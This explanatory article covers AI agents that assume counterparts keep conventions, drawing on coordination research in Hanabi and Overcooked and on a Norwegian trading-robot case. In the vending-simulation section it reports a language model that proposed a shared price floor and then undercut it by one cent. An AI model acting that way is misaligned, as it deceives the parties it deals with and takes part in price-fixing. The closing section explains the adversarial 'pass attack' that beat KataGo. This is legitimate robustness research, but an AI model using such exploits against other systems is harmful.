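# AI agents that rely on unwritten conventions and are exploited by counterparts who follow only the formal rules

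## Formal rules, conventions and what it means to be exploited

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Many agents now play games, trade on exchanges, bargain and divide work with other agents. Much of what an agent learns about its counterparts (the other agents it deals with, whether partners, opponents or trading parties) comes from the ones it trained with. If those counterparts always kept agreements, told the truth and left loopholes alone, the agent may act as though nobody could do otherwise. It will do well among similar counterparts but can lose badly to one that does whatever the rules permit.

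A Norwegian court case shows the problem in a very simple machine. In 2007 and 2008 the brokerage Timber Hill ran a trading robot on the Oslo stock exchange. All day the robot offered to buy and sell certain thinly traded shares, and it profited by buying at a slightly lower price than it sold. Two day traders, who did not know each other, noticed that the robot moved both prices after every trade, however few shares changed hands. According to the judgment of Norway's Supreme Court (Norges Høyesterett, 2012), each trader first bought a fairly large block of shares at the robot's normal price, then made a string of small purchases to push its prices up. Once the robot's buying price was high enough, the trader sold everything back to it. A full cycle usually took a few minutes. Prosecutors charged one trader with 42 of these episodes and the other with 30, and put their gross gains at 243,000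 and 156,442 kroner.

The robot's pricing made sense as long as people who bought a share wanted to own it, because each purchase then gave some information about demand. Nothing obliged the traders to buy for that reason. Their trades were real, they gave out no false information, and they sometimes lost money. Whether they had stayed within the law was less clear. A district court convicted them, an appeal court acquitted them, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in May 2012. Its leading judge found that their conduct fit the wording of the ban on market manipulation, but she acquitted them, "with doubt", because market participants regarded the method as accepted, the traders had acted openly, and they had done the market little harm. Another judge on the panel disagreed.

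### Rules and conventions

Formal rules are what a game, contract or protocol permits and how it assigns payoffs, regardless of what players customarily do. The Oslo case suggests that people cannot always tell in advance where those rules end. In software, the rules on paper may also differ from the rules in the code. *Fig* (2026), which categorises the behaviour of AI agents in games, counts using such a mismatch as exploitation and has a separate category, betrayal, for abandoning an established arrangement when that brings an advantage. Under a broader definition that covers both, an agent exploits another when it gains at the other's expense by acting against an assumption the other relies on, but not when it simply plays better.

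The assumptions that matter most here are conventions. The standard account comes from the philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). One of his examples is the telephone service in his hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, which used to cut off local calls after three minutes. One person had to call back while the other waited, and residents settled on the original caller doing so. The opposite habit would have worked almost as well, as long as both people followed it.

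Lewis first defined a convention as a regularity in how the members of a group behave in a recurring situation, where everyone conforms, everyone expects everyone else to conform, and everyone prefers to conform provided that the others do. The last condition holds because the situation is a coordination problem, in which people do well by fitting their actions together. His fuller definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Convention* (2007) reproduces, adds that some other regularity could have served instead, that each person also wants the others to conform, and that all of this is common knowledge.

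Lewis also explains how such expectations grow. Someone who has driven all over the United States and seen nobody on the left infers that the next driver will keep right too. Each case of conformity strengthens the expectation, and the expectation gives everyone a reason to conform again. This is a good inference for drivers, but the economist Robert Sugden, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, argues that any record of past behaviour fits more than one rule. If a partner has cooperated a thousand times, that record fits both the rule "cooperate" and the rule "cooperate until a certain moment, then stop".

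Under Lewis's definition, nobody gains by breaking a convention while the others keep it. A driver who switches to the left lane when everyone else keeps right, for example, risks a crash. But people also use the word for many habits that don't fit this definition. Sugden gives the example of two academics who swap houses for their sabbaticals. Each is expected to look after the other's house, though each would find it easier to leave a mess. Sugden calls this a convention of reciprocity. To include such cases, he and the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf drop the requirement that a convention solve a coordination problem. This wider sense is needed to study exploitation. It defines a convention as a regular way of acting that each party follows because it expects the others to, though no rule requires it. Driving on the right and looking after a borrowed house both qualify, but a counterpart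 can gain only by breaking the second.

### Payoffs, promises and repeated play

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the difference exact. Each player receives a number, the payoff, for every combination of actions. A best response is the policy that earns an agent the most against a given policy of the others. An agent's security value is the highest payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the counterpart does. In the prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, defecting is the best response and also guarantees the security value. In each cell below, the row player's payoff comes first.

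| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 against a cooperator, compared with 3 for cooperating, and 1 against a defector, compared with 0 for cooperating. Defection is therefore the best response to either choice. It also guarantees a payoff of at least 1, called the security value, whereas a cooperator may get 0. Yet two players who both reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if all do so.

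Talking beforehand does not remove the prisoner's dilemma if it is only cheap talk, meaning that messages bind nobody and the sender loses nothing by sending them. Two friends who want to meet for dinner can rely on cheap talk because neither gains from naming the wrong restaurant. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who plans to defect can gain by promising to cooperate, so the promise carries little information.

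Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, saw this happen in a simulation in which language models ran competing vending machines. The models could email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All of them were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to TechCrunch, as quoted by Reece (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin to become the cheapest seller, though customers also benefit when a price-fixing deal is broken.

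Lewis has an example that looks almost the same, in which a few firms keep their prices in line without any agreement. He counts this as a convention because a firm that undercuts the others provokes retaliation and ends up worse off. So whether a price floor holds depends less on what the sellers have promised than on how the others respond when one of them breaks it.

Repetition can make cooperation the better choice. Suppose that after each round of the prisoner's dilemma there is a probability *d* of another, and that the counterpart cooperates until the first defection and defects ever after. An agent that keeps cooperating earns 3 a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − *d*). One that defects from the start earns 5, then 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation does at least as well when *d* is 1/2 or more. A known final round undermines cooperation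 because nobody can retaliate after it. Defection is then the better choice in the last round, and a player who foresees that has no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

Repeating a game makes cooperation possible but not certain, because always defecting is still a best response to a player who always defects. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents that trained with a varied pool of opponents learned to cooperate in the repeated game, while agents that trained against a single other learner fell into mutual defection.

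### Three kinds of counterpart

When a cooperative agent meets a stranger and the encounter goes badly, it may not be possible to tell why from the payoffs alone. The stranger may want to cooperate but follow a different convention. In Oberlin, the original caller rings back when a call is cut off. If an Oberlin resident phones someone from a town where the person who was called rings back, both will dial after the cut-off and hear a busy signal, and neither gains anything. AI agents that train together often have this problem with new partners because they develop private signals. In *NestRL* (2026), pairs of agents that had adapted to each other during training succeeded every time with their training partners but only 18.75% of the time with partners they had never met.

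In this case, it helps an agent to be flexible by finding out what its partner does and joining in. The agents in *ConventionPlay* (2026) test whether a partner can follow a better convention before they settle on one. When some conventions were worth more than others, these agents earned 10 to 50% more than the comparison agents with partners who could adapt, and up to 5% less with partners who could not.

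A rules-only counterpart pursues its own payoff by any permitted action and feels no obligation to follow conventions. It need not be hostile, and it will keep an agreement as long as doing so serves its interests. Flexibility is the wrong defence against such a counterpart, because adapting to one that takes more than its share lets it keep the excess. Changing the payoffs does work. When Timber Hill stopped its robot from shifting prices after every trade, the day traders lost their opportunity. The prospect of retaliation in a repeated game can also change the payoffs, as can contracts and penalties.

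Some counterparts want only to do harm, and neither approach influences them. A single round of the prisoner's dilemma cannot reveal such a player, because defecting is both the selfish move and the spiteful one, but a stag hunt can. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, two hunters who go after a stag together get 2 each, a hunter who goes after hares gets 1 whatever the other does, and a hunter left alone with the stag gets 0. A rules-only player who expects the other to hunt the stag will hunt it too, since 2 is more than 1. A player who leaves for the hares, knowing that the other is waiting by the stag, gives up 1 to make the other lose 2. This is self-sabotage, which means hurting a partner through actions that no payoff-seeking agent in that game would choose. The threat of lower payoffs does not deter someone who already accepts a lower payoff in order to do damage.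 The remaining options are to avoid the encounter or fall back on the security value, which a player can by definition guarantee against any counterpart.

In games of pure conflict, such as Go, selfish and spiteful play are the same, because one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The distinction matters when the parties' interests only partly conflict, which Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) call mixed-motive settings in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They expected much research on cooperation to focus on settings of pure common interest, and argued that research on mixed-motive settings had to complement it, because problems of trust, deception and commitment arise there.

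### When relying on a convention pays

An agent usually has to choose before it knows which counterpart it faces. Take a buyer who can either pay a supplier at once, relying on the convention that suppliers deliver what was ordered, or guard against trouble by insisting on a written specification first. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, made the trusting choice in one of Andon Labs' vending simulations. It paid a supplier before it had an order specification, and the company, as Futurism reports, put the model's weak results down mostly to "too much trust in its environment and its suppliers". Give the choice some illustrative payoffs for the buyer:

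| | Counterpart keeps the convention | Counterpart breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Rely** | 10 | −20 |
| **Guard** | 6 | 0 |

Let *p* be the probability that the counterpart keeps the convention. Relying earns 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) on average, or 30*p* − 20. Guarding earns 6*p*. The two are equal when 24*p* = 20, so relying is better only if *p* exceeds 5/6, about 83%.

An agent trained where *p* was 1 never encountered the outcomes in the right-hand column. Relying scored 10 every time and guarding scored 6, so it learned always to rely, which was correct in that population. In a population where *p* is 0.7, it averages 1 per meeting, while an agent that guards averages 4.2. The trusting agent's average is still positive, so it may not be able to tell from its own results that anything is wrong. Its average turns negative only when *p* drops below two-thirds.

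Always guarding is a mistake too. It gives up 4 in every meeting with a cooperative counterpart, and at *p* = 1 that is every meeting. This is the loss from a false alarm, in which an agent treats a cooperative counterpart as an exploiter. Dafoe and colleagues describe a version of it from traffic. A driver waiting for a parking space blocks the cars behind him. He would gladly let them pass if he could be sure that none of them would take the space, but he can't be, so everybody waits.

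The threshold of 5/6 comes from the relative size of two errors. An agent that trusts a counterpart who breaks the convention loses 20 compared with guarding, and one that guards against a counterpart who keeps it gives up 4 compared with relying. The first error is five times as large, so relying makes sense only when the odds of good faith are better than five to one. An agent that could recognise each counterpart in advance would avoid both errors. At *p* = 0.7 it would average 7, against 4.2 for constant guarding, so any method of telling counterparts apart could add at most 2.8 in this example.

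All of this treats *p* as a fixed property of the population, which is reasonable when counterparts act out of habit but not when they respond to the agent. Game theorists met the same problem in fictitious play, a model that George Brown introduced in 1951, in which each player gives the best response to how often its opponents have chosen each action so far. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer objected that such a player overlooks strategic interaction, because it acts as if its opponents' behaviour never changed when they are also watching and adjusting. For example, a supplier might deliver faithfully nine times out of ten, which keeps *p* above the threshold. If it notices that the buyer never asks for a specification, and if cheating is profitable, it can stop delivering altogether, and a buyer that still always relies on the convention will lose 20 at every meeting.

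## How training with familiar partners turns habits into assumptions

Training can teach a buyer to trust every supplier even if nobody programmed it to. Most game-playing agents learn by reinforcement learning, which means they try actions, receive a numerical reward, and shift towards the actions that brought more of it. They need other players to practise with, and copies of the agent itself are the easiest to supply. Training against or together with these copies is called self-play.

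Self-play produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. In two-player games of pure conflict, all optimal policies are interchangeable, so it matters little which one training finds, at least against an opponent who also plays optimally. Cooperative games are different, as Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) explain in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* with the example of robots that have to avoid a collision. Two copies that train together will settle on swerving left or on swerving right, and either works. When robots from separate training runs meet, they crash half the time.

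A policy is a rule for choosing an action from everything a player has seen so far. Let J(π₁, π₂) be the average total reward when one player follows π₁ and its partner follows π₂. Self-play searches for the pair with the highest J:

π* = arg max J(π₁, π₂)

Both policies come from the same training run, and the formula includes no other partner. A pair that scores 24 together and 2 with everyone else therefore rates higher than a pair that scores 23 with anyone. Researchers measure the difference through cross-play, in which they train several pairs separately, swap the partners and let the new pairs play. Zero-shot coordination means cooperating well with a new partner without practicing together first.

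### Situations that training never reaches

An agent learns only from the situations it encounters, and two copies of the same policy playing together encounter relatively few. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) examines the effect of this in Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share a kitchen and deliver soups. When a human player left plates on several counters, trained agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. They knew how to do every step needed for the next soup, but they had not seen a kitchen in that state. An agent whose partners had always walked clockwise would have the same trouble with a partner who walked counterclockwise.

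In one small guessing game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons to light a bulb. There are twice as many bulbs as buttons, and the bulb's number is odd for one animal and even for the other, whichever button she presses. Bob can therefore guess correctly with any partner without agreeing on a convention. Yet agents trained through self-play failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned only the few bulbs its own Alice used. A Bob that trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got every pairing right.

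Gessler and colleagues then tried a simple remedy in Overcooked itself. They recorded games between separately trained agents and used moments from those games as starting points for further self-play. The agents still never trained with a stranger, so they could not form shared habits with one, but they now had experience of the situations that strangers create. Most of what had looked like a clash of conventions in Overcooked was inexperience with these situations. The average cross-play score rose from 59 to 140 in a layout called Counter Circuit, and from 138 to 193 in another called Forced Coordination, where the self-play score was 200.

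A counterpart can also exploit the agent's inexperience by steering play towards situations the agent has never seen.

### How a partner's habit becomes evidence

Wider experience does not help when an agent has misinterpreted its partner's actions. Researchers study this mostly in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The deck has five colours with cards numbered from 1 to 5, and the team tries to play each colour in order, scoring up to 25 points. Players see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player may play a card, discard one, or use one of eight hint tokens to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. The team loses one of its three lives if a player plays a card out of order.

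Suppose a partner points to a card and says it is green. The card must be green, because the rules forbid false hints. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, call this grounded information. If the partner gives colour hints only for playable cards, "green" also means "playable", but that second meaning comes from the partner's habit and no rule guarantees it.

As an invented example, suppose that 30% of the green cards an agent holds at such moments are playable. If its training partner hints colours only for playable cards, every hinted card is playable, and the agent learns to play it at once. With a new partner who hints colours regardless of playability, a card hinted as green has only a 30% chance of being playable, so the same response loses a life seven times in ten. The hint is identical in both cases, but what the agent should conclude from it depends on the partner's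 policy, and self-play exposes the agent to only one policy.

Players can build further habits on existing ones. For example, not playing a card that a partner has marked as playable can become a signal for something more urgent. As *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) notes, these are conventions in Lewis's sense, since other regularities would have worked equally well. Human players who agree on a convention usually know that other groups use different ones, whereas an agent trained through self-play has encountered only its own.

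Agents trained with familiar partners can score far lower with new ones. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained twelve Hanabi agents with a leading self-play method. The agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with copies of themselves and 2.52 when paired with one another. In one bad pairing, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second".

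Self-play does not always end this way. In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025), an agent called R3D2 learned by self-play and still scored about as well with separately trained versions of itself as with an identical copy. The outcome also depends on whether the training partner keeps changing. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2021), Cui, Hu and colleagues trained a series of agents, each to cooperate with the one before it. When they finished training each agent before starting the next, the new agent overfitted to its unchanging partner and picked up arbitrary signals. When they trained the whole series at once, so that every partner was still learning, the agents relied less on such signals.

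### The lever game and other-play

The lever game reduces the problem to a single choice. Two players who cannot talk each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same one, both receive its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers have a reward of 1 and the tenth has a reward of 0.9. A pair trained through self-play settles on one of the nine higher-reward levers and scores a perfect 1 in training. A separately trained pair does the same but has no reason to settle on the same lever. When players from the two pairs meet, they match one time in nine on average, for an average reward of 0.11.

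Two people who thought about the problem might both choose the lever that pays 0.9, because it is the only one that stands out. Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, gets agents to do this by shuffling labels. In every training game, each player receives its own randomly relabelled version of the levers. "Pull lever 3" now refers to different levers for the two players and succeeds only one time in nine. Shuffling cannot hide the 0.9 lever, since no other lever pays the same, so choosing it earns 0.9 every time. In the formula, the agent now maximises its average reward with all relabelled versions φ(π₂) of its partner:

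π* = arg max E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

The relabellings φ must be symmetries, meaning that they leave the rules and rewards of the game unchanged.

Pulling the 0.9 lever still succeeds only if the partner pulls it too. It earns nothing with an agent from ordinary self-play, which always pulls one of the other nine. To do well with many different self-play agents, an agent should pick one of those nine and accept a success rate of one in nine. Other-play works because both sides use it. Hu and colleagues explicitly assume that all the designers have agreed on a learning method, though not on how to label the levers.

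In Hanabi the colours are interchangeable, so other-play shuffles them. This raised the average cross-play score of the twelve agents from 2.52 to 15.32. Teaching the agents to predict whether a card was playable, without other-play, raised it to 17.65, and combining the two raised it to 22.07. Self-play scores stayed at about 24 throughout.

Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and lost all their lives in 45% and 85% of games respectively. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. The sample is small, but the self-play agent scored far lower with people than it had with similar agents. It had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in the random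 seed, the number that sets the starting point of training.

### What relabelling leaves in place

Shuffling colours removes only the conventions that depend on which colour is which. One agent in the Hanabi experiment used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". That convention is as arbitrary as the others, but shuffling doesn't remove it because every colour means the same thing.

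Treutlein and colleagues use a two-round game with two levers to demonstrate a more basic difficulty. In each round, players get 1 for pulling the same lever and −1 for pulling different ones, and after the first round each sees what the other did. The levers are identical, so both players choose at random at first and match half the time. If they match, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating or both switching. If they don't, they choose at random again. Each rule earns 0.5 on average when both players follow it, and other-play rates the two as equally good. But when a player who repeats meets one who switches, every match in the first round leads to a mismatch in the second, and the average falls to −0.5. In their experiment, some training runs learned to repeat and others to switch.

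Hu and colleagues argued that other-play was the best possible method for their problem. They assumed that only one policy would score highest, but the lever game shows that this can be false. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that the same flaw explains part of the roughly eight-point gap between self-play and cross-play that remained in Hanabi when agents used other-play alone.

They also found a repair, in which a developer trains several policies, scores each with a fixed random function, and keeps the one with the highest score. If all developers use the same function, they keep compatible policies, and the researchers proved that this is optimal for the problem as stated. But they were not satisfied, because a shared random function is itself an arbitrary convention agreed in advance, which their work was meant to avoid. They concluded that the problem should be restated so that developers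 can share the general idea of a method but no code, parameters or random seeds.

Few experiments have met that stricter standard. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, came closer than most. They wrote 22 variants of other-play for Yokai, another cooperative card game, and kept the 11 that played competently. Agents from the same variant scored an average of 4.89 with each other, and agents from different variants scored 4.85, so differences in the code hardly affected scores. However, one team wrote all the variants, and the experiment covered only one game.

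*Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) widens the set of relabellings used in other-play. Ordinary other-play allows only relabellings that leave the game's rules unchanged, and somebody has to list them beforehand. An expected return symmetry is any exchange of actions and observations that turns the best self-play policies into others that score equally well. Two teams may use different signals and still be equivalent in this sense. An agent can find these symmetries by itself by training several self-play policies and searching for exchanges that preserve their scores. It then runs other-play with them.

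In Hanabi, the self-play agents averaged 4.02 in cross-play. Other-play with all 120 colour shuffles raised this to 8.61, and other-play with only 11 learned symmetries raised it to 21.64, while self-play scores fell only from 24.04 to 23.74. Other-play did much better in the earlier experiments, which used a different underlying learning algorithm. The method cannot solve the game with two levers and two rounds, because swapping the levers does not turn "repeat" into "switch".

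An even simpler approach is to reward agents for keeping their choices random during training, which discourages them from settling on a private code. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) set a record for Hanabi cross-play by adding this reward to otherwise ordinary self-play. In Yokai, the method seemed to need so much randomness that the agents could no longer coordinate at all.

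### Ignoring what a partner's actions imply

Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, goes after the inference itself. At every turn a Hanabi player has to judge what cards it probably holds, which depends on how it reads its partner's past actions, and what will happen after its move, which depends on the partner's future actions. Self-play uses the same policy for both judgements. Off-belief learning reads the past as if it came from a fixed reference policy, π₀, and expects the future to follow the policy that the agent is now learning, π₁. The value of a position is then

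V(what I have seen) = average of V^π₁(true state), over the states that π₀ makes likely.

If π₀ acts at random, a hint of "green" shows only that the card is green, because a random player is equally likely to give that hint whether or not the card is playable.

During training, a separate model guesses which hands would fit what the agent has seen if everyone had been playing the reference policy, π₀. The program deals one of these imagined hands, plays on from there with the current policy, and adjusts the agent according to the result. A private code therefore never improves the agent's results. Even if the partner meant "playable" by "green", the card in the imagined hand is no more likely than chance to be playable. Hu and colleagues proved that a given reference policy leads to the same result in every training run, so separately trained agents should match.

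Another game, about a cat and a dog, illustrates off-belief learning. Alice sees the animal and Bob has to name it, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a lamp without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal himself. She can also leave the game with 1 point. Self-play agents used the lamp and scored 10 with their own partners. With new partners, about half the pairs scored −10, because one agent took "on" to mean a cat and the other took it to mean a dog. Agents trained with off-belief learning removed the barrier and scored 5 with every partner.

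Playing Hanabi without conventions lowered the agent's score by about three points. Repeating the procedure, with the finished policy as the new reference, could recover some of those points. A level-2 agent assumes that its partner's past actions came from a level-1 agent, which does share useful facts, and each higher level makes the same assumption about the level below it.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Clone Bot |
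|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 16.76 |

Clone Bot imitates people who played Hanabi online. Agents trained with off-belief learning did about twice as well with it as other-play agents did, even though off-belief learning used no human games. Rank Bot signals that its partner should play a card by hinting the card's number. Other-play agents play well with Rank Bot because it is also an other-play agent.

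### A harder kitchen

Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 because success in the original game had turned out to depend more on experience than on coordination. In the new version, cooks see only their surroundings, and in the layouts below only one of them can see which recipe to prepare. In Grounded Coordination Simple, that cook can press a button that shows the other the recipe, for a penalty. Test-Time Simple has no button, and the cooks find out only whether a delivery was correct, so new partners must work out a signal while they play. The table gives average scores in self-play, then cross-play.

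| Method | Grounded Coordination Simple | Test-Time Simple |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154, −55 | 145, −81 |
| Self-play with unfamiliar starting points | 156, −17 | 161, −55 |
| Other-play | 122, 4 | 121, −3 |
| Best response to a varied population | 64, 46 | 35, 6 |
| Program written by GPT-6 Astra | 138, 137 | 161, 155 |
| Program written by Claude Fable 5.1 | 134, 134 | 174, 172 |

Training from unfamiliar starting points had solved most of the original Overcooked, but in this version it still left cross-play scores below zero. Agents trained in self-play had learned to signal, for example by leaving an ingredient on the middle counter, but new partners did not know what the signals meant. Some agents stopped moving, and others kept delivering the wrong dish.

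Expected return symmetries helped less in Grounded Coordination Simple than in Hanabi. Muglich and colleagues used them to raise the cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8, but the self-play score dropped from 162 to 28. The gap nearly closed mainly because the agents became much worse with their own partners, so a small gap doesn't prove good coordination. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) reports a similar result in OvercookedV2. When agents were rewarded for random choices, cross-play caught up with self-play only after self-play had fallen a long way.

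The last two rows come from Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*. They asked language models to write the agent as an ordinary computer program, told them that it would have to cooperate with independently written partners, and let them test and revise it. Although the models could test a program only with copies of itself, as in self-play, their programs had the best cross-play scores in all six layouts. Gessler and colleagues had expected progress to require new learning algorithms, which this method did not use.

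Separate runs of one model may agree partly because they tend towards the same solutions, but models from different companies were also compatible. The models don't seem to have simply memorised the kitchens, since GPT-6 Astra could not correctly name any of the six layouts. A likely reason for the success is that the task description mentioned strangers, whereas the formula for self-play does not include them.

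### Partners who do have conventions

Agents that avoid conventions have trouble with partners who use them. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Hammond, Craggs and colleagues, 2024) makes this criticism of both other-play and off-belief learning, and the Rank Bot scores support it. A level-1 agent takes a hint of "3" to mean only that the card is a 3, so it misses the request to play it, and the pair scores 10.83.

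Hammond and colleagues' own method also shuffles labels, but it does so to expose the agent to more codes and teach it to recognise which one its partner is using, whereas other-play does so to make agents give up private codes. They tested the method on a game with ten equal levers and two rounds, with partners who always pull the same lever. An agent trained with five such partners learned to copy its partner's first choice and averaged 1.2 matches with them. With partners who might pull any of the ten levers, it averaged only 0.6, because it did not follow them to the five levers it had never seen used. An agent trained with shuffled labels learned to follow any partner and averaged 1.1, the most one can expect when the first choice has a one-in-ten chance of matching and the second always matches.

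In Hanabi, agents that had trained with six partners improved from 13.09 to 15.40 points with unfamiliar partners of the same type. They had learned to give fewer colour hints, which were the hints an unfamiliar partner was most likely to interpret differently. This made them worse partners for agents trained with off-belief learning, which rely heavily on being told colours directly.

People often agree on conventions before they start playing. Serious Hanabi players use published sets, and Chirra and colleagues point out that the usual definition of zero-shot coordination excludes such prior agreement. They gave their language models one such set in plain English. The resulting programs cooperated with a bot that follows the same conventions better than earlier methods did, but they scored below the strongest agents in self-play and ordinary cross-play. ConventionPlay instead leaves the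 choice of convention until the agents meet.

### A partner who wants something else

All these methods assume, as part of their mathematical setting, that every player receives the same reward. Hu and colleagues state this outright in the other-play paper. Both players lose a life when a hint is misunderstood, so no partner has a reason to cause a misunderstanding. Shuffling the colours produces a partner who uses different signals, but never one who gains when the agent loses. In their paper on off-belief learning, Hu and colleagues left games with separate payoffs to future work.

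A level-1 agent trained with that method can't be misled by false signals, because it reads nothing into its partner's signals. But the method drops only the assumptions about what the partner has done, so the agent still expects the partner to act helpfully from now on. Consider a version of the cat and dog game in which Bob earns 10 whenever he names the wrong animal and Alice's payoffs are unchanged. An Alice trained by off-belief learning still gives up 5 to remove the barrier. Bob sees the cat, says "dog", and leaves Alice with −15. She could have guaranteed herself 1, her security value, by leaving the game at the start, but in training removing the barrier had always earned her 5.

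## The pass attack on the Go program KataGo

The agents in the cooperative games above never trained with anyone who gained from their mistakes. A program that learns Go through self-play trains only against such opponents, but it can still learn habits that others can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes one in KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The researchers built an attacking program that plays so badly that amateurs beat it. It still won almost every game against a version of KataGo with professional strength, by getting KataGo to end the game too early.

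### How a game of Go ends

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. A player with nothing left to gain can pass, and two passes in a row end the game.

At that point the board usually still contains some dead stones, which are stones their owner could not save if play went on. Capturing them would take time, so people normally agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Of the six sets of rules in Online-Go.com's *go rules comparison matrix*, four leave the matter to agreement between the players, and the other two, the Japanese and Korean rules, have special procedures. Players who disagree can resume the game and settle the question on the board,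 so it is fairly safe to leave dead stones where they are.

Computers need rules that don't depend on agreement, and they usually play by the Tromp-Taylor rules, which John Tromp and Bill Taylor set out in *The game of Go*. A player scores one point for each of her stones on the board and one for each empty point that connects only to her colour. Empty points that connect to both colours count for nobody. The ten rules do not mention dead stones. An optional amendment lets players agree on removals after two passes. If they don't agree, the game ends only after four passes. Taylor put such matters in the comments because he thought they arose from "convenience, impatience, and a desire (usually) to play with physical equipment".

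The two ways of counting can give opposite results. Suppose KataGo and its opponent have 70 stones each, and the opponent controls a corner of 90 points. KataGo has all its stones in the other 271 points, where the opponent has also left 20 hopeless stones and the 181 empty points connect to one another.

| | KataGo | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| **Players agree that the 20 stones are dead** | 271 | 90 |
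| **Every stone on the board counts** | 70 | 110 |

KataGo could avoid the second result by capturing the stones before it passes. Under Tromp-Taylor rules this does not lower its score, because a stone placed in its own territory counts the same as the empty point it fills.

### The attack, move by move

KataGo consists of a neural network and a search procedure. The network takes a board position, suggests moves and estimates who will win. The search then tries possible continuations, and each step is called a visit. Without search, the network plays about as well as a top-100 European professional. With 64 or more visits per move, KataGo is superhuman.

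The researchers trained their attacking program, the adversary, against a copy of KataGo that could no longer learn. The adversary had no access to the network's internal workings, but it could submit any position and see which moves the network favoured. Training the adversary took about 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

*Pass attack*, a page on the researchers' website, describes the strategy that emerged. The adversary takes a corner of the board and lets KataGo surround the rest. It then places weak stones throughout KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture most of them and win by a wide margin, but it passes before capturing them. The adversary passes too, which ends the game. The adversary scores its whole corner because there are no KataGo stones in it, while KataGo gets nothing for the empty points around the adversary's scattered stones.

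In a sample of 250 games played without search, KataGo passed and lost in 247, and it won the three games in which it did not pass. After its last move, its network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by about 86.

All versions of the research report that the adversary won more than 99% of games against KataGo without search, but they give different win rates against KataGo with search. One 2022 abstract of *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* reports a win rate of over 50% against a nearly superhuman KataGo, and another reports over 80%. A January 2023 version, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, reports over 77%, but by then Wang and colleagues had also released a different attack.

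The final paper gives much lower figures for the pass attack. Against KataGo with 8 visits per move, the adversary won 15.3% of games if it ignored KataGo's search and 87.8% if it simulated that search exactly. At 16 visits, it won only 8% even with exact simulation, and from 32 visits the attack no longer worked. These results are hard to reconcile with the early claims about nearly superhuman play. They are more consistent with the findings of KataGo's creator, David Wu, who tried to reproduce the attack and found that the network alone made the mistake but a tiny amount of search prevented it.

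The adversary was still bad at Go. *Human games*, another page on the website, lists two games in which one of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 314.5 and 253.5 points. An older KataGo network, playing without search, lost every test game even to a program that placed its stones at random.

### Did KataGo lose on a technicality?

Go players objected to the result at once. *Befuddling AI Go Systems* (He, 2022) reported the argument that the same tactic would lose badly under more common rules. Some critics went further and said that KataGo had played exactly as its human users would want and that the researchers had judged it by rules it was not made for.

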